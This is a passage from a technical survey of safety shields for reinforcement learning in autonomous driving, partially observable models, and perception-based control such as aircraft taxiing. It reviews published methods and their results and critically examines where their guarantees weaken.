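A joint model of the shielded car, the other car and the pedestrian would have 204 × 793 × 145, or about 23 million, states. For the scenario with both road users, Bouton and colleagues solved two smaller problems instead, one with about 162,000 states for the other car and one with about 30,000 for the pedestrian. The shield permits an action only if both solutions permit it. If there is no such action, the shielded car brakes hard, which they say is always safe in this scenario.

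But an action that both solutions permit may still be unsafe. Suppose the shielded car is halfway through its turn, with another car approaching from the side and a pedestrian about to step onto the crosswalk ahead. Coasting may be safe with respect to the other car if the shielded car accelerates next, and with respect to the pedestrian if it brakes next. Both solutions then permit coasting, although the shielded car can't accelerate and brake at the same time. Adding the two risks doesn't solve this, because each is calculated for a different next action.

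In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) solved the joint model of one other car and one pedestrian, which has 23 million states. Their shield can therefore account for interactions such as the other car stopping for the pedestrian. For busier intersections, they split the scene into pairs of one car and one pedestrian and use the same table for every pair. Five cars and five pedestrians make 25 pairs, while a joint model at the same resolution would have about 4 × 10²⁷ states. Bouton and colleagues report that the complete system outperformed both a rule-based driver and ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation. However, road users in different pairs can still require incompatible actions.

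*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes the same problem in a simulated car park, where a learned controller steers a car along a planned path. The program creates one probabilistic shield for each nearby pedestrian and permits only actions that every shield allows. With two pedestrians, there could in theory be no such action, and the behaviour of the combined shield is then undefined. This never happened in the experiments, probably because full braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds.

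To build the car's model, Cano Córdoba ran a detailed simulation of a real vehicle from many speeds and pedal positions and counted the resulting changes in speed. The pedestrian model is much cruder. At every step, a pedestrian takes a new random velocity, independent of the last. Its standard deviation in each direction is 2 m/s for adults, 1 m/s for elderly people and 3 m/s for children.

These speeds are less cautious than they look because random changes of direction mostly cancel out. After 18 steps, an adult walking straight ahead at 1.4 m/s has gone as far as three standard deviations of the modelled displacement. With a long enough lookahead, the shield therefore treats ordinary walking as a rare event. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that leaving out momentum is unrealistic but considers the effect small because pedestrians are slow.

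The experiments compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, for 20 seconds each. Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 0.65 m/s³ with the shield and 1.00 m/s³ with the emergency brake. Average brake use fell from 0.39 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance to pedestrians was almost the same, at 4.07 and 4.20 metres. The results varied widely between arrangements. They are evidence of smoother driving but not of fewer accidents, because Cano Córdoba doesn't report collision counts. The shield received pedestrians' positions as numbers, and its model doesn't account for wrong or missing detections.

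### Everything that other drivers may legally do

Set-based shields for driving need no probabilities, because they combine reachable sets with a verified fallback manoeuvre, as the robot arm's shield does.

Driving shields are difficult to design because the designer must decide what other drivers might do. Krasowski and colleagues explain that researchers often weaken the requirement to legal safety, which doesn't count unavoidable accidents caused by others. For example, suppose a car at 25 m/s wants to change lanes behind one travelling at 20 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the car behind needs half a second to react. It would need about 52 metres to stop, while the car in front would need 25, so the shield allows the lane change only if the gap is at least 27 metres.

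If the traffic model let the car behind in the new lane accelerate into the car ahead at any time, the rear car's reachable set would soon cover the whole lane and no lane change would ever count as safe. Under legal safety, the shield has to leave the rear driver enough room to react, and that driver is then responsible for keeping a safe distance. The guarantee therefore covers only accidents that the shielded car would cause.

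The reachable sets also have to include everything that real vehicles can do within those rules. If the car in front could brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it would stop in 20 metres and the required gap would grow to 32 metres. A shield that assumed 8 m/s² could approve a lane change that ends in a collision.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites work that applies set-based shields to city traffic using "invariably safe braking sets." *Brain-SAD* (2026) also builds a set of safe actions while driving. It calculates how hard the car must brake for each risky vehicle nearby, excludes actions that brake less than the largest of these requirements, and picks the remaining action closest to the agent's choice. This is projection. The method starts from a list of nearby vehicles, so another component must have detected them.

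### Acting on old observations

Processing sensor data and applying the brakes both take time. If the total delay is δ steps, the shield has to choose an action based on an observation that is δ steps old.

Suppose the shield last observed another car 40 metres from a crossing and approaching it at 10 m/s, and the observation is 1.5 seconds old. If that car can change its speed by at most 2 m/s each second, it is now between 22.75 and 27.25 metres from the crossing and moving at 7 to 13 m/s. The shield can calculate its own car's position more precisely because it has a record of the commands it has sent since the observation. An action counts as safe only if it is safe in every possible current state.

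Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute such shields by extending the usual worst-case game:

1. Solve the game without delay.
2. For a delay of one step, take each observed state together with the command already sent, and list every state that could come next. Permit an action only if the solution without delay permits it in all of them.
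3. Use this solution to compute the one for two steps, and continue up to the maximum delay.
4. After each round, remove commands that could lead to a stuck state, so that the next game is smaller.

When the shield blocks an action, it can choose a replacement that maximises either robustness or controllability. Robustness is the number of steps between the current state and the nearest unsafe one, and controllability is the longest delay under which the car could still stay safe. Because the current state is unknown, the shield compares the average of the chosen measure over all possible current states.

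Synthesis time grows exponentially with the delay for shields that maximise robustness. When the car and its opponent each have three actions, every additional step of delay can multiply the work of choosing replacements by nine. The measured growth in two driving scenarios was slower:

| Delay | Intersection with another car | Crosswalk with pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
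| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

At the last measured rate, computing a shield for a 3-second delay at the intersection would take about two hours. But these models are small. The intersection model has only four variables (each car's distance and speed), which give about 1.1 million states.

Shields that maximise controllability took about the same time to compute for every delay, because the computation always solves the game up to a preset maximum delay. In a grid where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child, both types of shield usually chose the same replacement action. With a pre-shield on the same grid, increasing the delay from zero to three steps reduced the robot's score from 50.1 to 30.2 and increased the number of interventions from 117 to 182 per game.

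### Delayed shields in CARLA

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic streets and vehicle physics. The shields protected a more reckless version of CARLA's built-in driver, not a learned policy. The tests therefore show whether the shields can correct a reckless driver, but not how they would affect a learning agent.

In the first scenario, two cars approach an intersection without signals. With longer delays, the shield braked the car earlier and often switched on and off, because it prepared for worst-case behaviour that didn't happen. The car avoided a collision in every situation tested, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs. In the second scenario, pedestrians near a crosswalk could move up to 1 metre in any direction every half-second. The shield sometimes reached a stuck state because of rounding, though no violation followed.

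The shield used distances and speeds that the simulator supplied after a delay, rather than camera or lidar data. A real system would need a reliable upper limit on the delay, since the guarantee fails if even one observation arrives later than that.

It would also need a broader model of other drivers. To be cautious, Cano Córdoba and colleagues overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. This is right for the shielded car, but the model also limits the other car's braking to 2 m/s². A real driver can brake several times harder and stop in the middle of the intersection.

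The published labelling function is also questionable. It defines a collision as both cars being equally far from the crossing, which includes two cars that are each 50 metres away on different roads. It also excludes the case where one car is on the crossing and the other is 2 metres short of it, although real cars are long enough to overlap there.

### Road users the car can't see

Even an up-to-date observation doesn't show what is behind a building. In their scene-decomposition work, Bouton and colleagues added simulated sensor errors and obstacles that block the view. Measurement errors grow with distance, the sensors miss a visible road user 10% of the time, and they never detect a hidden one.

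Five recurrent neural networks, trained on 3,000 simulated 40-second trajectories, then estimate where the other car and the pedestrian are and how likely each is to be present. New cars appear at a constant rate in the simulation, so the estimated probability of a hidden car rises while the shielded car waits where its view is blocked.

The agent values each action by averaging over the five estimates, which can reduce the effect of one network's mistake but can't recover a car that all five missed. The model checker's safety probabilities still assume exact positions and speeds, so the proof doesn't cover the networks' errors. The system also starts with a list of detected objects, each with an identity that never changes by mistake. A real perception system would have to produce that list from raw sensor data.

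*Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments* (Haritz, Wanke and Liebig, 2024) divides the road ahead into equal sections and describes each by how soon another road user will enter it, how soon that road user will leave, whether an intersection begins or ends there, and who has the right of way. This description has the same format on every map, so an agent can use it on roads it has never seen. Where something blocks the view, the program adds an imaginary stationary car at the edge of the nearest hidden area.

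The shield applies an emergency brake of 7 m/s² when two conditions hold:

- The distance to the point where the paths cross exceeds the stopping distance by less than a set margin.
- The other road user has the right of way.

At 50 km/h the stopping distance is about 14 metres, so with a 3-metre margin the shield would brake between 17 and 14 metres from the crossing point. If another car first appears when only 10 metres are left, the rule as published doesn't trigger, although braking would still reduce the impact speed. The rule also ignores a driver who should yield but doesn't. Haritz and colleagues give no proof of safety and rely on tests instead.

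The tests ran for 1,000 episodes on large, randomly generated road networks with 30 to 120 cars and as many pedestrians. The reported metric is collisions divided by average speed. Multiplying this ratio by the average speed gives almost exactly whole numbers, which suggests that they are the collision counts. The last column lists these inferred counts.

| Driver | Average speed | Collisions divided by speed | Implied collisions |
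| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-to-collision rules | 24.20 | 5.0 | 121 |
| The same, creeping forward at blocked views | 21.04 | 2.43 | 51 |
| Accelerates to 50 km/h, with shield | 23.03 | 0.13 | 3 |
| Standard car-following rules, with shield | 23.01 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Learned on random roads, with shield | 19.80 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Learned on one small network, with shield | 20.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The third driver simply accelerates to the limit and holds its speed, yet with the shield it had only about three collisions. The shield and the imaginary cars therefore account for nearly all of the improvement. Haritz and colleagues report a 50.5% advantage for one learned agent over the other, but this appears to be the difference between one collision and two. They say that simulated vehicles caused the few collisions involving their learned agents.

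A hidden car may already be moving, so assuming that it is stationary doesn't cover the worst case. From 10 metres away, a car that starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s² reaches the crossing point in 2.6 seconds, but one already travelling at 50 km/h takes 0.7 seconds. A set-based shield could assume the higher speed, but the autonomous car would then have to drive very slowly past every parked van.

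The experiments ran in a two-dimensional simulator that calculates which areas are visible and gives exact measurements of everything in them. Haritz and colleagues write that using the method on real roads would take considerable effort, because it needs correct speeds, distances and predictions of where other road users will turn. They expect this to require both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with lasers but has trouble recognising objects.

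## When the state is hidden but the sensor model is known

Many systems have to act without knowing their current state, such as a car approaching a blocked view, a rover with an unreliable position sensor, or a robot that can see only two cells ahead. If the designer knows how the sensors behave, a shield can compute which states are possible and permit only actions that are safe in all of them.

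The standard model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). It adds a set of observations to an ordinary MDP and specifies the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives the observation but not the state.

### Updating a belief by hand

The belief b gives the probability of each state, given all the actions and observations so far. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

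b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / c

Here O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′, the sum runs over all previous states s, and c makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the corridor robot can't tell which row it is in, and *climb* now always works. All columns are alike, so three states are enough: upper row, ledge and lava. A sensor reports "upper" or "ledge" and is right 80% of the time. The robot starts in the upper row, moves right and gets the reading "upper".

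| | Upper row | Ledge | Lava |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting belief | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After *right* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Multiplied by the chance of reading "upper" | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Divided by the total, 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0 |

If the sensor had reported "ledge", there would still have been a 69% chance that the robot was in the upper row, because sensor errors are more common than slips.

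The belief support is the set of states with a probability above zero. Here it is {upper row, ledge} after either reading. Updating the support doesn't require probabilities, because a state belongs to the new support if some state in the old one could lead to it and it could produce the latest observation.

### Staying among the winning supports

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines deep reinforcement learning with a shield that tracks the belief support. Before training, a program computes the winning supports, from which some policy never enters an unsafe state and reaches the goal with probability 1. At each step, the shield permits an action if every support that could follow it, one for each possible observation, is winning.

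If the only requirement in the corridor is to avoid the lava, {upper row, ledge} is winning, because *climb* takes the robot to the upper row from either row. The shield therefore permits *right* when the robot is certainly in the upper row. Afterwards the robot may be on the ledge, where a second *right* could drop it into the lava, so the shield permits only *climb*. The robot has to climb after every move right. If it could see its row, it would have to climb only after a slip, which happens on about one move in ten.

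Whether a policy has zero chance of a violation depends only on the belief's support, which is the set of states with nonzero probability. The chance of a violation is Σ b(s) · (chance of a violation from s), where b(s) is the probability of being in state s. This sum is zero exactly when the chance is zero from every state in the support. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses this fact to replace infinitely many beliefs with finitely many supports.

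A list of safe states would not be enough, because a robot's safety also depends on whether it knows which state it is in. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the only safe exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A robot that has to leave can do so safely if it knows which room it is in, but otherwise it may take the wrong exit.

Like other worst-case shields, this one needs a model of every possible transition and observation, but not their probabilities, and extra transitions don't make it unsafe. But the goal is guaranteed to stay within reach only if the model's transitions match the real system's exactly, since a transition that exists only in the model might be the only route to the goal. If they do match, every winning support has at least one permitted action, and an agent that keeps trying all permitted actions reaches the goal with probability 1, though there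 is no limit on how long this may take.

### The number of supports

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports. The three-state corridor has seven, of which only {upper row} and {upper row, ledge} occur under the shield. A model with 37 states has up to 137 billion.

The number of supports that can occur depends on how many states produce the same observation. The table shows the six tasks that Carr and colleagues used, with counts of observations and supports from Junges and colleagues. In the underlying models, each state produces exactly one observation, so all states in a support share the same observation.

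| Task | States | Observations | Possible supports | Time to compute the shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle: cross a maze of traps from an uncertain start | 37 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s |
| Refuel: drive a rover with noisy position and battery readings | 270 | 36 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s |
| Rocks: collect a valuable rock, not a dangerous one | 331 | 65 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s |
| Evade: escape a faster robot with limited vision | 4,232 | 2,202 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 s |
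| Intercept: catch a robot before it leaves | 4,705 | 2,002 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 s |
| Avoid: keep away from patrolling robots | 5,976 | 3,300 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 s |

Evade has over a hundred times as many states as Obstacle but only a tenth as many supports, because its observations reveal much more.

The program searches for simple policies that choose an action from the latest observation alone, and records the supports from which each policy wins. This lets it handle this many supports without visiting them one by one. Later policies can aim for a recorded support instead of the goal, because a winning policy from there is already known. The program needs to store only the largest winning supports, because a winning support remains winning when some of its possible states are ruled out.

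Junges and colleagues tested 12 models with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. Their search finished on all 12 in 2 to 753 seconds, while a standard model checker applied to the full set of supports finished on three. The search can miss supports that need a more complicated policy, which makes the shield stricter but not unsafe.

### The effect on deep reinforcement learning

Carr and colleagues tested the shields with five deep learning algorithms. The table gives their results for one of these, REINFORCE, as the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

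| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, since the shields used accurate models. The last row is more surprising, because once the shield was removed, Snake agents trained with it played worse than agents trained without one. Phasing out the shield lets the agent experience a few bad outcomes and learn to avoid them. The low count during training may partly reflect how often the shield was still on, but the five violations after training suggest the agent had learned most of what the shield enforced.

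The shields also sped up learning in most tasks. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. The shielded agent therefore received the goal reward much more often.

Giving an agent the belief support as an extra input also helped it learn, but didn't keep it safe. In Obstacle, one unshielded agent rated moving south highest because it was much better than the other actions from some of the cells the agent might have been in. Moving south from the other possible cells led towards a trap, and the agent hit it.

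The shield helped less in two tasks. In Evade, a shielded agent acting at random reached the goal only 8% of the time, compared with 1% without the shield. Training with the shield improved the reward only slightly. In Refuel, an unshielded agent could often reach the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The shielded agent had to turn back and recharge, so it did worse when episodes were very short.

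### Splitting the model into regions

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the number of supports by computing a separate shield for each region of the model:

1. Divide the states into regions, such as the four quarters of a grid. For tasks with an adversary, use one region for each combination of the agent's quarter and the adversary's, which makes 16.
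2. Add to each region the states just outside it that the agent could enter in one step. Treat these border states as endpoints.
3. Keep all unsafe labels, including those on border states. If the region doesn't contain the goal, make it the region's goal to exit towards a region that leads there.
4. Compute a shield for each region, in parallel if possible.
5. During the run, give each shield the part of the belief support that lies in its region. Permit only actions that every shield permits.

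If the agent may be in either of two cells, one in the top-left quarter and one in the top-right, each shield checks one cell, and the agent can take only the actions that both shields allow.

For this to work, all regions must receive the same history of actions and observations, and their transitions and observation rules must match the full model. Neighbouring regions must also have the same border states and mark the same ones as unsafe. The regional supports then make up the full support, so every possible state is checked. These shields divide one agent's state space and don't rely on assumed guarantees, unlike the assume-guarantee shields for several agents.

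The next table compares the two approaches. "Timeout" means that the computation took more than 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Task and grid width | States, full model | Time, one shield | States, one region | Time, all regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 8 | 65 | 18 s | 37 | 5 s |
| Obstacle, 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
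| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | Timeout | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 6 | 270 | 6 s | 101 | 6 s |
| Refuel, 8 | 641 | 109 s | 270 | 24 s |
| Refuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | Timeout | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 6 | 4,232 | 142 s | 1,833 | 120 s |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 10 | 16,391 | Timeout | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Evade, 16 | Timeout | Timeout | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
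| Intercept, 7 | 4,705 | 116 s | 2,501 | 32 s |
| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | Timeout | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Splitting the smallest Obstacle grid increases the time from 1 to 2 seconds, because each region still contains 26 of the 37 states. Splitting starts to reduce the time at 65 states in Obstacle and somewhere between 270 and 641 in Refuel. In Evade, it reduces the time by 15% at 4,232 states and by 86% at 10,368.

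The largest model with a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest one counted with regional shields has 49,235, about five times as many. The widest Evade grid was too large to count. If its number of states grows with the fourth power of its width, because two robots each move in two dimensions, it has about 107,000 states, roughly ten times as many as the largest model with a single shield. Neither ratio supports the gain of two orders of magnitude that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe.

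The agents with regional shields had no violations. The unshielded agents had 3,153 and 1,023, but these counts are probably reused, since they are identical to those in the 2022 study, which used six tasks while this comparison used four. During training, 75% of runs with regional shields succeeded, compared with 90% with a single shield. Both reached 95% after training.

Under the safety theorem for regional shields, no permitted sequence of actions reaches an unsafe state, but the agent may get stuck in a state where the regional shields have no permitted action in common. The theorem also doesn't require that a region can keep the agent safe from every border state where it may enter.

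An earlier method, from *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023), checks the exits of each room, starting with the room that contains the goal and working backwards. A room's shield may use an exit only if the next room has a winning policy starting from that exit.

This check can reject safe states. In one of the paper's grids, a robot just inside the second room has traps on two sides. It can stay safe by stepping back into the first room and retrying the door until it slips one cell further, past the dangerous spot. Checking each room separately cannot prove this, because the first room's plan relies on the second room's starting cell being safe, and the second room's plan relies on returning to the first.

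### Possible but very unlikely states

A support-based shield treats a state with a one-in-a-billion probability the same as a state with a probability of one half. In the corridor, it blocks a second move to the right even though the chance of falling into the lava is 0.027 × 0.1, or about 0.3%.

If the robot stood still and took ten more independent readings, all of them "upper", each would divide the odds of being on the ledge by four, leaving a probability of about one in 38 million. The ledge would still be in the support, so the shield would still block *right*. A single "upper" reading would be enough to allow *right* if the sensor could never report "upper" on the ledge, but with an error rate of even one in a million, the shield would block *right* just as it does at 20%.

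The agent can unblock some actions by making observations that rule states out completely. In one Evade run, the shield blocked two directions because the other robot might have been nearby, and the agent used its turn to scan the whole grid. The Evade shield also blocked moves with a tiny chance of a collision, which helps explain why it improved the reward so little. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, find that blocking actions over such small risks can make a shield unusable when a neural network interprets the sensor data.

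A shield could use the full belief and permit actions whose risk is below a threshold, but it would need accurate probabilities for both the dynamics and the sensors. It would also be subject to the trade-off between safety and permissiveness that Heck and colleagues proved for probabilistic shields.

### Planning during the run

Before each step, an online planner searches for a good action given the current belief, so it doesn't need a policy for every possible belief. One widely used planner, POMCP, represents the belief as a collection of particles, each a guess at the current state, and simulates possible futures from them.

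Sheng and colleagues add support-based shields to POMCP in two ways. One removes unsafe actions only from the next decision, and the other removes them throughout the simulated futures. The second usually works better. On a 9-by-9 Refuel grid, the planner had an average return of 742 without a shield but entered unsafe states 40 times per run. Both shields eliminated these entries, but shielding only the next decision lowered the return to −262, while shielding the whole search raised it to 905. A planner that ignores the shield in later steps can choose an action because of later moves that the shield will block. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) also argues that safety checks outside the search lead to worse plans.

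Sheng and colleagues used shields for separate rooms to handle a Rocks model with 1.2 million states. A single shield for the whole model was not ready after an hour. With the room shields, the planner entered no unsafe states in ten runs, but its return was 540, compared with 1,008 without a shield, and each step took 1.4 seconds instead of 0.87.

Using particles weakens the guarantee because the support omits any possible state that no particle represents. Each run starts with 10,000 particles, and that many independent particles have a 37% chance of missing a state whose probability is one in 10,000.

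Other online methods use the probabilities in the belief. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) blocks actions that don't fit rules describing how an expert expects the planner to behave. In an example Sheng and colleagues give from related work, a robot may move fast only if the probability of a cluttered aisle is below 7%. The expert writes the form of the rule, and a program fits the 7% threshold to the planner's earlier decisions. Such a rule can allow actions despite unlikely dangers, but it reflects how the planner usually behaves and doesn't prove that moving fast is safe.

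*ConstrainedZero* (2024) trains a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from a belief, and its search selects actions whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, the planner relaxes the threshold, then tightens it again when the estimates allow. This helps the planner avoid getting stuck, but the limit it enforces can be looser than the one the designer chose.

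## When a neural network estimates the state: where guarantees weaken

When the state is hidden, a shield requires a model of how often the sensor gives each reading in each state. Nobody can write down such a model for a camera, because its images vary with the light, the weather and everything in view, and the neural network that estimates the state from an image makes errors that follow no simple formula. A shield that treats the estimate as the true state can allow an unsafe action even if it is otherwise correct.

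Researchers often study this problem with an aircraft-taxiing task, in which a plane must use a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. From each image, a network estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading. Scarbro and colleagues divide the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, which gives 15 safe states. At every step the plane moves forward and goes straight, left or right. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. In their model, the plane carries out a command correctly 90% of the time and otherwise does one of the other two.

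Suppose the plane is at the far left of the taxiway and pointing left, but the network reports that it is pointing right. The model gives these chances of failing on the next step:

| Command | True state: pointing left | Reported state: pointing right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 95% | 5% |
| Left | 95% | 5% |
| Right | 10% | 90% |

A shield that looks one step ahead with a threshold of 20% should permit only *right*. Given the reported state, it instead blocks *right* and permits the other two commands, both of which almost certainly end in failure. The shield's model and calculation are correct, so checking them more carefully would not help.

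### A set of states instead of one

Conformal shielding, which Scarbro and colleagues published in 2025, makes the network report every state that is reasonably likely. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any trained network:

1. Run the network on calibration images, which played no part in its training, and record the probability it gives to each correct answer.
2. Choose a cut-off that all but about 5% of these probabilities reach.
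3. For a new image, report the set of all answers whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time, or whatever percentage the designer chooses. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new image in among the calibration images would make no statistical difference.

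The shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield would permit it in every state in the set. If the set contains both headings from the example, no command has a risk below 20% in both states, so the shield blocks every command. Uncertainty about the distance does less harm. If the plane points left in every state in the set, but the set includes all five distances from the centreline, turning right has a one-step risk of at most 10% in each state.

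Scarbro and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at random positions on a simulated taxiway and saved 5,500 camera images, each with the robot's true position and heading. They used 825 of these (15%) for calibration. For a confidence level of 99.5%, the standard formula sets the cut-off at the fourth-lowest probability among the 825, so a few difficult images determine how large all the sets are.

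### Failing less often by stopping more often

A model checker then calculated how often the plane would fail or get stuck in runs of up to 30 steps. It used a table instead of processing images. The table listed, for each true state, how often the network had produced each set on the test images.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures rarer, but the larger sets left the shield without a permitted action more often. The plane completed more runs at 95% than with an ordinary shield that used the network's single best guess, but fewer at the higher levels. A stricter risk threshold also led to more stuck runs.

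These two outcomes are hard to compare because a stuck run ends immediately and so can't fail later. A shield that stopped every plane at the first step would have a failure rate of zero. The failure rate therefore has to be read together with the share of runs the plane completes.

How serious it is to get stuck depends on how the system can respond. A taxiing plane can brake and hand control to a pilot, in which case a stuck run is only a delay, but a plane in the air can't stop. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another image, stopping or alerting an operator, though they leave these responses out of their model.

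### Why the guarantee doesn't survive the loop

Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove that every permitted action is safe with the chosen probability, assuming perfect perception afterwards. The proof would be simple if the calibration images came from the states that the shielded plane visits. But the shield restricts the plane's actions, which affect where it goes next, so turning the shield on changes the mix of images.

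Suppose the sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the centreline but only 79% of the time near the edge. If 80% of the calibration images come from near the centreline, the average is 95%. If the shielded plane then spends half its time near the edge, the average falls to 89%, even though the camera and the network are the same. If the shield keeps the plane closer to the centreline, the average rises. The calibration data alone can't show which will happen.

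Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded plane, collecting new images, recalibrating and repeating. But recalibration changes the sets, which change the shield, which changes the images. They leave open whether this process converges and whether it would support a guarantee. They also leave open a guarantee for whole runs. Even if each set contained the true state with probability 95%, independently of the others, every set in a 30-step run would contain it only 21% of the time.

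*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the same circular dependency for a vehicle or robot whose movements change how nearby people or machines behave. It updates the policy in steps and enlarges the conformal sets in advance to cover the change each step can cause. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies this idea to controllers with a learned model of the dynamics. It calculates how much the model's error can grow when the policy changes and limits each update accordingly.

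*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how far a new policy may depart from it. If no situation becomes more than twice as likely as before, an error rate of 1% can rise to 2% at most. But small differences multiply over a run, so a policy that makes each action up to 1.1 times as likely can make a particular 30-step run more than 17 times as likely.

A guarantee for the taxiing plane would still require a limit on how much more often the network errs when the plane takes a different path. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), which verifies a shield for robots that interact with others, assumes that the robot's actions don't change the data. It warns that its guarantee may fail when they do, and suggests switching to a more cautious shield whenever the robot's estimates are poor.

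### Measuring the errors in each state separately

The average in the example changed because the plane spent its time in different places, not because the error rate at any place changed. Scarbro and Mangal call a change in the states visited *control-based shift* and a change in the error rates themselves *deployment shift*. Their method, interval shielding, estimates a separate error rate for every state. This removes the problem of control-based shift, because the separate rates don't depend on how often the plane visits each state.

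The method counts how often the network gives each reading in each true state and puts a confidence interval around each rate, as the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do for the dynamics. The taxiing model has 16 states (15 safe and one failure) and 16 readings, so it has 256 rates. For 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct at once, each can have only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong. Ten errors in 100 images then give an interval from about 0.02 to 0.25, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 if only one rate were being estimated.

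Because the error rates are uncertain, the shield can't calculate a single belief. It keeps a range of beliefs that contains every one consistent with the intervals and with the readings so far. Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states and a system that doesn't move:

- Before the reading, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6.
- The reading has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2.

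The lowest new probability of state 1 comes from combining the least favourable values:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.538

The most favourable values give the highest:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.871

An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore has a worst-case safety probability of 0.538, so a shield with a threshold of 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would calculate 0.727 and permit it.

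With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to store, because the number of corner cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal store only the lowest and highest probability of each state. They compute these limits by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Bayes' rule isn't linear, since it multiplies two uncertain quantities and then divides, so their method replaces the product with linear upper and lower limits and removes the division by rescaling the variables. The resulting range may be wider than necessary, but it includes every possible belief.

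To test an action, the program finds the lowest probability, across all beliefs in this range, that an ordinary shield with perfect perception would permit it. The interval shield permits the action if this probability is at least a chosen threshold, β.

### How much of the guarantee remains after 20 steps

Scarbro and Mangal prove that, if the true error rates lie inside the intervals, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

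(βγ)ᴴ

Here γ is the lowest probability that an action the ordinary shield permits will keep the system in a safe state. In the experiments γ is 1, so the plane would never have failed with perfect perception. Every failure in the tests came from uncertainty about the state.

The table compares the guarantee with 200 simulated taxiing runs at each threshold.

| β | Guaranteed safe for 20 steps | Runs without a failure | Stuck runs |
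| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 4% | 56.5% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 74.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 66% | 26.5% |

With a threshold of β = 0.95, the guarantee over 20 steps is only 36%. To guarantee 90% over the same 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.995, and the shield would probably block nearly everything. The measured results are much better than the guarantee because the proof assumes the worst permitted case at every step, and because stuck runs are counted as free of failures.

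The formula has the same form as the bound for per-step thresholds on ordinary shields. But on a grid, the designer can lower the threshold to one in a thousand because the shield is given the state. When the images leave 10% uncertainty about the state, changing the threshold cannot remove it.

### Results on the taxiing task

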